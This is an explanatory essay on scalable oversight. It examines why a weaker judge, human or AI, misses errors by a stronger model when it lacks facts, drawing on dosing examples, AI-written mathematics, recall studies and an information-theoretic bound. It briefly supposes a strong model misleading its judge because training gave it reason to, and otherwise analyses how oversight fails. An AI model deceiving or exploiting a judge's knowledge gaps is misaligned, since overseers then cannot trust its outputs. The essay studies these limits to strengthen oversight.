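# When the judge knows less than the model: knowledge gaps as a limit on overseeing stronger AI

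## Judging a model that knows more than you do

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker judge can reliably supervise a stronger AI model. The judge, or overseer, is the person or AI model that decides whether the strong model's output is acceptable. The strong model knows more than the judge or reasons better. The same problem arises in everyday use. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask how a user can decide whether to accept a language model's claim when the model supplies an argument that the user could not have produced.

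When a judge makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge, giving it more time may not help. Suppose a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a language model how to take methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and the model tells her to take 10 mg once a day. She should take it once a week, and daily doses can kill. A judge that doesn't know this has no reason to object, since 10 mg is an ordinary amount and people take many drugs daily. It would probably approve the answer even after rereading it for an hour.

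Suppose a doctor orders 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram for a child who weighs 18 kg, and the model calculates the dose as 370 mg instead of 270 mg. A judge that accepts this answer had both numbers it needed but did not multiply them.

The methotrexate verdict is a knowledge-bound error, a wrong verdict that comes from the judge lacking a fact and that more thinking alone would not correct. The paracetamol verdict is a reasoning-bound error, because the judge had all the facts it needed but did not work through them. An AI judge can think more by using more test-time compute, which is computation the model spends when it answers (such as longer reasoning or several samples) while its trained parameters stay the same. A little more test-time compute would very likely catch the 370, but no amount would supply the fact that the interval is a week. The judge could look the drug up, but it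 would then be bringing in outside information, not just thinking longer.

Real cases are often less clear-cut. A judge that knows how toxic methotrexate is might suspect that a daily dose is wrong without knowing the correct one. An AI judge may also have a fact stored in its parameters and still fail to produce it when asked.

### Why checking is often easier than producing

A judge can often check the work of a better solver. For example, solving a sudoku may take an hour of trial and error, but checking the finished grid takes 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and box, plus a glance to confirm that the solver didn't change the printed clues. The judge doesn't need to be good at sudoku or trust the solver, because whether the solution is right depends only on what is in the grid.

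Formal proofs extend the same advantage much further. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a proof in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to check every step against logical axioms. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any human to digest. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day later. Programmers have also written the kernel in several languages, so comparing the versions is likely to expose a bug in any one of them.

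The instruction "Take 10 mg once a day" contains no internal contradiction for a judge to find. Whether it is correct depends on what the drug does in the body, so the judge needs access to a record of those effects to check it.

Zhang and colleagues sharpen the difference by counting a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. In their example, a model tells a conference organiser that a schedule contains no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random against the fixed records of speakers and rooms, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/*J*. Without the records, the organiser can still question the model, but a conflict will go undetected as long as the model's replies are consistent with each other. The same assurance is therefore a checkable claim to a judge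 who can test it with what they have, and testimony to a judge who must take it on trust. For example, the methotrexate answer is testimony to most patients but a checkable claim to anyone holding the package leaflet.

### Two gaps with one name

In this section, the generator–verifier gap is how far a judge's ability to check answers lags behind the strong model's ability to produce them. When the gap is wide, wrong answers get past the judge.

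People who work on test-time compute use the same phrase for the difference between a single model's skill at solving a problem and its skill at recognising a correct solution. A wide gap is useful when recognition is the stronger skill. If a model solves a certain kind of puzzle on one attempt in ten but can always tell a right solution from a wrong one, and its attempts are independent, it will find a right solution within twenty attempts with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This only works if the model can recognise the right answer. A model that never learned the dosing interval for methotrexate may well guess "weekly" at least once in twenty tries, but it can't tell that this guess is right. So a model's skill at checking its own sudokus is weak evidence that anyone can check its medical advice.

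A judge can also fall short for reasons other than missing facts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges and separated two kinds of disadvantage. In some tasks the judge had a knowledge gap, because the strong models had information it lacked, such as a passage hidden from it. In others, such as mathematics, coding and logic, it had a capability gap, because it was the weaker reasoner. The two can be told apart by giving the judge the missing information and checking whether its verdict becomes correct with no added skill. For example, a patient's chart may be all a skilled diagnostician needs, but a first-year student could have the whole chart and still get the diagnosis wrong. Strong models tend to be ahead in both knowledge and capability, so it is hard to tell afterwards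 which gap caused the judge to miss a given mistake.

The model might give a daily dose because its training data contained the mistake or because its training gave it a reason to mislead. Either way, the judge makes the same error for lack of knowledge. But the model's motive affects how much its testimony counts as evidence. Testimony from a model that shares the judge's aims is decent evidence, as a good doctor's word is, while testimony from a model with other aims may be no evidence at all.

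### What hangs on a verdict

Developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards in training. A person or another model judges samples of the strong model's output, and training makes the kind of output the judge preferred more likely. A judge that doesn't know whether a drug should be taken weekly or daily has no basis for rewarding the true answer over the false one, so training will favour the false answer if it reads better. Zhang and colleagues note that much of the work on scalable oversight uses oversight to produce training signals of this kind.

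Verdicts also decide which models are released. To check whether a new model is safe to release, a developer has a person or another model judge a sample of its answers on medicine or computer security. The check is only as good as the judge's ability to tell a wrong answer from a right one. After release, the judge is often the user, who has one answer and no second opinion.

### The 722 manuscripts

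Mathematics is the clearest current case of AI producing work faster than people can check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An unreleased model had produced most of the work. It had tried roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Refereeing a long technical paper can take years, according to the mathematician Melissa Lee in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A colleague of hers tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

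OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for about 300 of the results (roughly 42%). For the rest, readers had only the manuscript and their own expertise. Mistakes surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had repaired fourteen more manuscripts by 10 October, and adds that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

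A wrong sign is a very clear example of a reasoning-bound error, since the evidence was on the page for any reader able to follow the paper. Other errors in AI-written proofs look similar. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the use of OSVerify, an AI proof checker, on eleven OpenAI preprints. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. The notes also describe how GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof of a conjecture from 2022. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong with the repaired version. OSVerify then found an error that broke it, though every reviewer had the same proof. These few cases cannot show how often OSVerify itself misses errors, but they do show that a better checker can find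 errors that others miss in the same text.

Formal proof removes this sort of slip, but Lean only establishes that a proof proves its formal statement. Somebody still has to decide whether that statement is the one the manuscript claims to prove, and sometimes it isn't. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI manuscript whose theorem requires a two-dimensional complex (a shape built out of points, edges and triangles), while the Lean version leaves out that requirement, as OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges. The paper also tested whether six language models could tell if informal and formal statements matched, using 197 pairs from 18 Lean projects. The best model was right 83% of the time, while answering "mismatch" every time would have scored 56%. Another model proposed the reference answers and a human settled the uncertain ones, so the score partly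 measures agreement between models.

People make mistakes here too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), language models audited fifty statements that humans had already translated into Lean and reviewed, and found translation mistakes in eleven.

The same trouble affected OpenAI's most famous result, its solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which it published in September with a Lean proof. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

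On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. When OpenAI announced the result, everyone outside the committee had only the company's word for it.

By late November mathematicians had not caught up. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone yet understood one of the October proofs, which touches on his own research. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go much further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that a theorem deserves belief only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of manuscripts guarantees that people cannot sort signal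 from noise fast enough. Their complaint is largely about understanding, but a proof can be correct before people understand it, and Kim himself is glad that somebody has solved the problem. The outlook for correctness seems better. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to turn out right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries about the portion without Lean proofs.

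Mathematics is also a favorable subject for a judge, because nearly everything needed to check a proof is in the proof or in published work it cites. The judges therefore mostly lacked time, skill and patience, and a better checker can supply some of each. The judge of the methotrexate answer could have plenty of all three and still approve it.

A judge can only reason about information it already has, so more thinking corrects reasoning-bound errors but not knowledge-bound ones. If the knowledge gap between strong models and their judges keeps growing, knowledge-bound errors will make up a growing share of wrong verdicts. Past some point, better oversight requires giving the judge new information. The nearest source is usually the strong model itself, which is also the one being judged, so what can it provide that the judge has good reason to believe?

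## What it means for a judge to lack a fact

The help a judge needs from the strong model depends on why the judge lacks the fact. Suppose an AI judge approves the daily dose of methotrexate because its reasoning leaves out that the drug should be taken weekly. This could happen for at least four reasons, and more thinking would help with only two of them.

The judge may never have stored the fact. A language model learns facts when training on text adjusts its parameters. If the judge's training text hardly mentioned methotrexate, or the judge was too small to retain what it read, it can't recall the interval, however long it thinks.

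The judge may have stored a fact and still be unable to produce it, like a person with a name on the tip of their tongue. A model *encodes* a fact if its parameters hold it, and *recalls* the fact if it can state it when asked. Thinking often brings the fact back, though not always.

A judge may lack a fact because it is in a document the judge wasn't shown. For example, a doctor's prescription may read "once weekly", but the judge sees only the model's answer and can't work out the prescribed frequency by reasoning. Kenton and colleagues deliberately put their judges in this position by hiding passages from them.

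The judge could also infer the missing fact from others it has. Suppose it doesn't know how people take methotrexate, but the pharmacy record in front of it shows that the patient collects four 10 mg tablets every 28 days. That is one tablet a week, so the judge will reject the daily dose if it does the division. If it doesn't, its error is reasoning-bound, and more thinking may well correct it.

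A judge is information-limited when it lacks the information it needs, as with the unseen prescription or the fact it never stored. It is compute-limited when it has the information but hasn't used it yet, as with the pharmacy record. A judge that encodes a fact but can't recall it could be either. If thinking brings the fact back, the judge was only compute-limited. If thinking never does, the judge will approve the same wrong answers as one that never learned the fact, so for practical purposes its error is knowledge-bound.

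Showing the judge the prescription would reveal whether it erred because it hadn't seen the document. It is harder to tell a fact the judge never stored from one it can't recall, because a wrong answer looks the same in both cases.

### Telling a missing fact from one the model can't reach

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes facts a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but can't retrieve (lost keys). The test uses only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

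They define a fact as a statement that links two entities. One of their facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The source text names the band before Paterson, so they call a question direct if its answer is Paterson, because it follows the order of the text, and reverse if its answer is the band.

For each question *q* they sample eight answers from the model, and a second language model grades them against the reference answer. The question grade is the share of correct answers among those the grader could mark as right or wrong:

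*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

Here *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. If a model gives three correct answers, one incorrect answer, two that are partly correct and two that don't address the question, its grade is 3/4, or 0.75.

A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 on at least one of two encoding tasks. Both tasks give the model the source text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about a hundred words. In one, the model continues the text, and in the other, it answers a question about the missing piece. A model that can't finish the passage even with this context probably didn't retain the fact. The model does both tasks without thinking, since otherwise it might work out the answer from other facts.

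A model counts as knowing a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 on all four questions asked without the passage: a direct question and a reverse question, each phrased two ways. This test is deliberately stricter than the test for whether the fact is in the parameters, which takes only one success, because a model that knows a fact should be able to state it however someone asks. Calderon and colleagues run the test for knowing twice, once with thinking on and once with it off.

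Combining the tests gives five profiles. The table shows how often each occurred in GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, two of the strongest models tested, and in the largest and smallest models of Google's open Gemma3 family, which have 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
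| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A sixth combination, in which a model knows a fact without thinking but fails both encoding tasks, occurred in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Calderon and colleagues attribute these cases to noise. They also repeated the analysis with other thresholds, up to 0.99, and found the same main pattern.

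The facts come from WikiProfile, a benchmark built for this purpose. It contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding tasks, the four knowledge questions, and a multiple-choice version of each knowledge question. Gemini-2.5-Pro drew the facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and wrote the questions. It then used Google Search to find questions with more than one defensible answer, and discarded a fact if any of its questions failed this check. Testing 13 models with and without thinking produced more than four million graded answers.

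GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, frontier models failed to recall 25–33% of them (the paper's results section gives 26–34%). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had encoded but didn't know directly, at least in models trained to think before answering. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts those models had not encoded, and some of those successes may be inferences, good guesses, or facts the encoding tasks missed.

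These results count against the idea that a judge's mistakes come mostly from facts it lacks. GPT-5 failed to state about 38% of the facts without thinking, but it recalled more than half of those when it could think, and only 4% of all the facts were encoding failures. If GPT-5 were the judge, it would be sensible to start by letting it think.

A small judge has stored fewer facts and gains less from thinking. Thinking let Gemma3-27B state about one in seven of the facts it couldn't state directly, compared with about one in a hundred for Gemma3-1B. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1B model to 23% in the 27B model, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32% because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could then fail to recall. The weaker the judge, the more it is likely to resemble the 1B model.

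The 95–98% figure is also high partly because Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could test small models too. They took these facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training text, and left out facts that change over time. A judge of advanced work often needs other kinds of facts, such as one patient's history, the conventions of a private codebase or last month's laboratory result. Wikipedia doesn't contain these, and in many cases no model has seen them in training.

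Within Wikipedia, obscurity reduces recall much more than it reduces storage. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited. Storage presumably also drops for facts from more obscure text, but WikiProfile can't show where that drop begins.

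### Why thinking helps a model remember

It is surprising that thinking helps models answer questions like where the band Oasis played its first show, since such questions don't break down into steps. Calderon and colleagues found that after models were trained to think, they more often got nearly all of their eight attempts at a question right. The improvement therefore can't be only because a model's answers vary more when it thinks, so that one of them happens to be correct.

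The Gemma3 models, which were not trained this way and thought step by step only because they were prompted to, did the opposite. The three larger ones became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be reliably right. That is worse for a judge, which usually gives only one verdict.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause. They used three models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, so both conditions draw on the same stored knowledge. They tested the models on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. For each question they drew 100 answers and computed pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@*k* for all three models on both sets, and in one case nearly doubled it. Even with 100 tries, the models without reasoning missed answers that they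 could reach with it.

Reasoning helped no more on multi-step questions than on simple ones, though the comparison is rough because there were few multi-step questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used Gemini-2.5-Flash to test two explanations that don't involve breaking a question into steps.

One reason reasoning can help is that the extra text lets the model compute more. A language model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, a word or piece of a word, so writing more tokens before the answer allows more processing, whatever their content. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

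The model might work better in reasoning mode regardless of the filler's length, so they also tried the sentence once. This helped less than repeating it, and since only the length differed, the length must have contributed. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

In one case, the model said without reasoning that Mary Engle Pennington was inducted into the US National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although the reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't carry out. The model also answered 2018 after a long run of filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

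Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, so the content must matter as well. Gekhman and colleagues call this second mechanism factual priming, in which the model writes down related facts that make the answer easier to recall. They extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, while meaningless text of similar length did much worse.

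For instance, without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, which it had produced itself. With filler of the same length instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

Priming can also mislead, because the model's own facts may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked every extracted fact with a model that could search the web. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate this gap. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

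In one simulation, keeping only the reasoning with true facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. The facts were checked with web search, however, so part of that gain comes from outside information. A judge thinking alone can't check its facts this way. If it "remembers" that most drugs for arthritis are daily tablets, it may become more willing to accept the wrong dose.

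Developers can also train a model to search its memory better. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already reasoned by default. Factual recall improved by an average of 0.8 percentage points, while mathematics scores fell for three of the four. They took this as a sign that training on mathematics and code had not taught the models to reason well about what they remember.

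They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by reinforcement learning on trivia questions, rewarding it for correct final answers and placing no constraints on its reasoning. Its score on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It improved by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that it hadn't trained on. On SimpleQA, which has harder and more obscure questions, it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant.

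The training supplied no facts about the test questions, so the gains most likely come from better access to what the model had already stored. The SimpleQA result is what one would expect if a model of this size hadn't stored most of those facts, though Ma and Hewitt didn't test whether it had. The reasoning didn't become visibly better either. Its average length grew from 94 tokens to 107, and the trained model often reached the right answer sooner. Someone reading a judge's reasoning may therefore be unable to tell whether it recalled a fact or made one up.

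### Recognising an answer the judge couldn't produce

In the experiments on thinking, the model has to produce an answer. A judge has an easier job, because the strong model has already proposed one. The judge only has to recognise whether it is right, which it can sometimes do even when it could not have recalled the answer itself.

GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9% of the WikiProfile facts it had encoded, but reverse questions about only 74%, and most other models showed a similar drop. When Calderon and colleagues gave the models four answer options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. The models had the connection in both directions but couldn't always produce it in reverse. Earlier researchers had called the drop the reversal curse and often took it to mean that a model that learns "A is B" doesn't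 learn "B is A".

Even a small part of the right answer can be enough for a model to produce the rest. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to complete. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions with answers of two or more tokens. The first token alone narrows down the possible answers, so they also compared correct openings with incorrect ones of the same type that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct openings more confidently, which suggests that they recognised them. They rarely produced these openings unaided because they ranked their own wrong ones higher.

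A candidate answer gives the judge a similar cue. If the strong model proposes "once a week", a judge that couldn't have named the interval may recognise it. But a wrong answer also gives the judge a cue. In the same study, Llama-3.1 models were less accurate with a plausible but incorrect first token than with no help. A judge that would have said "weekly" by itself might therefore do worse after reading "daily". It seems prudent to have the judge write down its own answer before it sees the strong model's.

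Multiple choice also makes recognition look easier than it is for a judge, who normally sees one answer and must accept or reject it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested models on single answers. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. At intervals they asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right one, and to reject a wrong one. The models consistently learned to verify before they could answer, and for a while some verified well above chance while answering almost nothing correctly. After further training on unrelated facts, the ability to answer collapsed, while the ability to verify declined slowly and levelled off.

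Recognition was less reliable when a fact changed. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences with a new answer and continued training. The models gave the new answer when asked to name it, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them. Writers seldom note which earlier claim a new one replaces. If a medical body lowers a recommended dose, a judge may approve either the current dose or the old one, even though it would give the current one if asked to name the dose.

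A judge also has to recognise errors well enough to be worth consulting. If a strong model is wrong one time in ten, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore measure a verifier by its accuracy minus max(α, 1 − α), where α is the share of wrong candidates. By this measure, a judge with 85% accuracy is useful when half the answers are wrong but not when a tenth are. The accuracy a judge needs rises as the strong model improves, although a less accurate judge may still be worth having if missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

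A judge loses the advantage of recognition if it has to list the acceptable answers in advance, because writing the list is a recall task. Developers sometimes have a model write such a list so that a simple program can do the grading. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that checks written this way tend to reject correct answers that the list omits. Having the same model sample more answers and verify them did not fix the lists. Other researchers have improved such checks with extra training, outside signals or several models together, but each of these adds information that the original model didn't have.

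When a fact appears rarely enough in the training text, a model also fails to recognize it. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, scores in NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor verify facts about the least-documented events. With somewhat better coverage they could verify a fact but not state it, and with good coverage they could do both. They could not do both for lottery numbers from any year, so a judge would have to look up the results of many draws.

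## Why more thinking cannot supply a missing fact

The case against relying on a judge's extra thinking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the judge's wrong verdicts are knowledge-bound.
2. Extra thinking only processes what the judge already has, namely its parameters, the question and the strong model's answer.
3. Nothing else brings the missing facts to the judge.
4. So most of the wrong verdicts remain however long the judge thinks, and the generator–verifier gap stays open.

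A theorem supports the claim that thinking only processes information the judge already has. The other two premises depend on who the judge is and how people set up the judging, and either can be false.

There is little evidence that most wrong verdicts are knowledge-bound. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models more often failed to recall a fact they had stored than failed to store it, but the models were answering questions, not judging answers. Nobody seems to have published how many wrong verdicts judges correct once they have the missing facts. The share of errors that are knowledge-bound would also vary a lot, and would probably be high for a very small model checking drug doses and low for a good mathematician checking a proof. Still, any judge will make some knowledge-bound errors, and the theorem concerns those.

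### Arbitrary facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. They also asked it for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and it gave three different dates in three attempts. None of them were in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

Thinking fixes the first mistake. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and counts one D. The individual letters aren't visible in a token such as "EEP", but a model that can spell already has the information it needs to count them. Thinking doesn't help with the birthday, because no pattern links a person's name to the day they were born. A model can't work out the date if it didn't see it in training.

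Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. Each question has a finite set of possible answers, all equally likely to be correct, and the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another, so learning every other birthday in the world would not help a model work out Kalai's. Kalai and colleagues also estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been through pretraining (learning to predict text) should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

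### The theorem

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, use arbitrary facts to work out what extra thinking can achieve. They define compute-only scaling as any procedure that does the following with a model whose parameters stay fixed:

- It sends the model a series of queries, each of which may depend on the question and on the model's earlier replies.
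- It collects the replies in a transcript.
- It computes a final answer from the question and the transcript.

More thinking here includes a long chain of reasoning, taking a hundred samples and choosing the most common answer, and reading the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. It excludes web search, documents and anything else from outside the model.

Let *A* be the true answer to a question *q*, *P* the model's trained parameters, *T* the transcript and *R* the final answer. Zhao and colleagues show that these form a Markov chain, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it:

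*A* → *P* → *T* → *R*

The proof goes through the transcript one step at a time. The procedure chooses each query from what it has already seen, and the model's reply depends only on its parameters and that query. Once training has fixed the parameters, the true answer can affect the transcript only through them. For example, Kalai's real birthday can influence what the model writes about it only if the date affected the parameters during training.

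Mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), measures how much seeing *B* reduces uncertainty about *A*. It is zero if *B* reveals nothing about *A*. The theorem is:

*I*(*A*; *R* | *q*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T* | *q*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *P* | *q*)

From left to right, the terms are the information about the truth in the final answer, in all the thinking, and in the parameters. This is a case of the data processing inequality, the standard result in information theory that processing data can't increase the information they contain about something else. The bound doesn't depend on the transcript's length, so it is the same for a million words of reasoning as for ten.

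A model is information-limited on a question if the right-hand quantity is small. It is compute-limited if the right-hand quantity is large and the middle one is well below it, so that more thinking can raise the middle quantity towards that limit.

A result known as Fano's inequality turns this ceiling into a minimum error rate. If a question has *m* equally likely answers, then

Pr(*R* ≠ *A*) ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *P* | *q*) + log 2) / log *m*

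For a birthday, *m* is 365. If the model has no information about the date, *I* is zero and the error rate is at least 1 − log 2 / log 365, or about 88%. The bound is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, but it holds however the model reasons about the question. Knowing only which half of the year the birthday falls in gives the model about one bit of information and lowers the bound to about 77%.

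A model can also decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues show that the share of questions it gets wrong is at least the share it answers minus the largest share it could get right. For birthdays it knows nothing about, that largest share is about 12%, so a model that always answers is wrong on at least 88% of questions, and one that answers half of them is wrong on at least 38%. If thinking longer makes a model more willing to answer but no better informed, it will give more false answers.

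A judge chooses between two verdicts, so *m* is 2. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − log 2 / log 2, which is zero. Any judge's error rate is at least zero, so in this form the corollary implies nothing about oversight.

### A bound for judges

Unlike a model answering alone, a judge sees the strong model's answer. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues allow for outside sources by adding them to the chain beside the parameters, which can raise the ceiling. The strong model's answer is one such source, and may be a very good one. Someone with no idea when Kalai was born can repeat the strong model's date and be right as often as the strong model is.

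But the judge has to decide whether to believe that date. Let *V* be whether the strong model's answer *a* is right, *V̂* the judge's verdict, and *J* the judge's parameters. The same proof, with the question and the answer both held fixed, gives

*I*(*V*; *V̂* | *q*, *a*) ≤ *I*(*V*; *J* | *q*, *a*)

Once the judge has read the answer, its verdict cannot contain more information about whether the answer is right than the judge's stored knowledge does.

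When there are only two verdicts, a bound used in Xu and Yu (2026) is a better way than the corollary to turn this into an error rate. *Probe Before You Preach* is about diagnosing why a pupil got an algebra problem wrong, but the bound applies to any classification. A classifier's error rate is at least 1 − π, where π is the probability of the most likely option given everything the classifier has seen. If the strong model is right 80% of the time and the judge has no relevant facts, π is 0.8 and the judge will be wrong at least 20% of the time. The judge can reach that minimum by accepting every answer, but then it catches no errors. If it instead rejects a fifth of the answers at random, it is right only 68% of the time.

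When right and wrong answers are equally common, the minimum error is 50%. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar figure with a different argument. They prove that a model's error rate when it generates statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when it sorts statements into valid and invalid. For facts it could not have learned, a model is wrong almost every time when generating and close to a coin toss when sorting. Checking is therefore easier than answering even here, but only because there are fewer options to choose from.

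Now suppose the judge knows some of the facts. The strong model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The judge has stored the relevant fact for 60 of the questions, but can recall only 30 of those facts without thinking. When it recalls the fact, its verdict is correct. Otherwise it accepts the answer, since that is its best guess. If it recalls the fact for a share *r* of the questions, its accuracy is *r* + 0.8(1 − *r*).

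| Facts the judge recalls | Accuracy | Errors caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 |
| 30%, without thinking | 86% | 6 |
| 50%, with thinking | 90% | 10 |
| 60%, everything it has stored | 92% | 12 |

Thinking is useful in this example because it helps the judge catch four more errors. But the judge cannot get above 92%, and it cannot catch the last eight errors until someone gives it more facts.

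Accuracy makes this judge look better than it is. If the strong model improves until it is right 95% of the time, a judge that recalls 30% of the facts will be right 96.5% of the time but will still miss 70% of the model's errors.

The table also relies on the assumption that the judge is as likely to know the fact when the strong model is wrong as when it is right. That is probably optimistic, because both models learned from similar text and will tend to be weak on obscure facts. In the worst case, all 30 facts that the judge recalls concern questions the strong model got right, so the judge catches no mistakes and its accuracy stays at 80%. If the 30 happened to include all 20 of the strong model's mistakes, the judge would be right every time. A small judge with unusual knowledge, such as knowledge of a hospital's own records, may therefore be more useful than a larger one that knows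 the same things as the strong model.

Whether an ignorant judge should accept everything depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a strong model is right 80% of the time, the judge should reject everything once a missed error is more than four times as bad as a needless rejection, which it easily could be for methotrexate. Rejecting everything is safer, but it takes no more knowledge than accepting everything, and it makes the strong model useless.

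### Where the bound does not apply

The bound does not apply to mathematics. The birthday theorem works because the true answer could have been any of 365 dates, but the prime factors of 1591 could only have been 43 and 37. The question determines the answer, so the judge is missing no information, and Fano's inequality does not limit the judge's accuracy.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses how someone can know that 1591 = 43 × 37 without knowing the prime factors of 1591. The proposed answer is that knowing here means knowing how to work something out, and a person can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring. A judge's errors on such problems are reasoning-bound, so the premise that most errors are knowledge-bound fails for a judge who mostly checks proofs.

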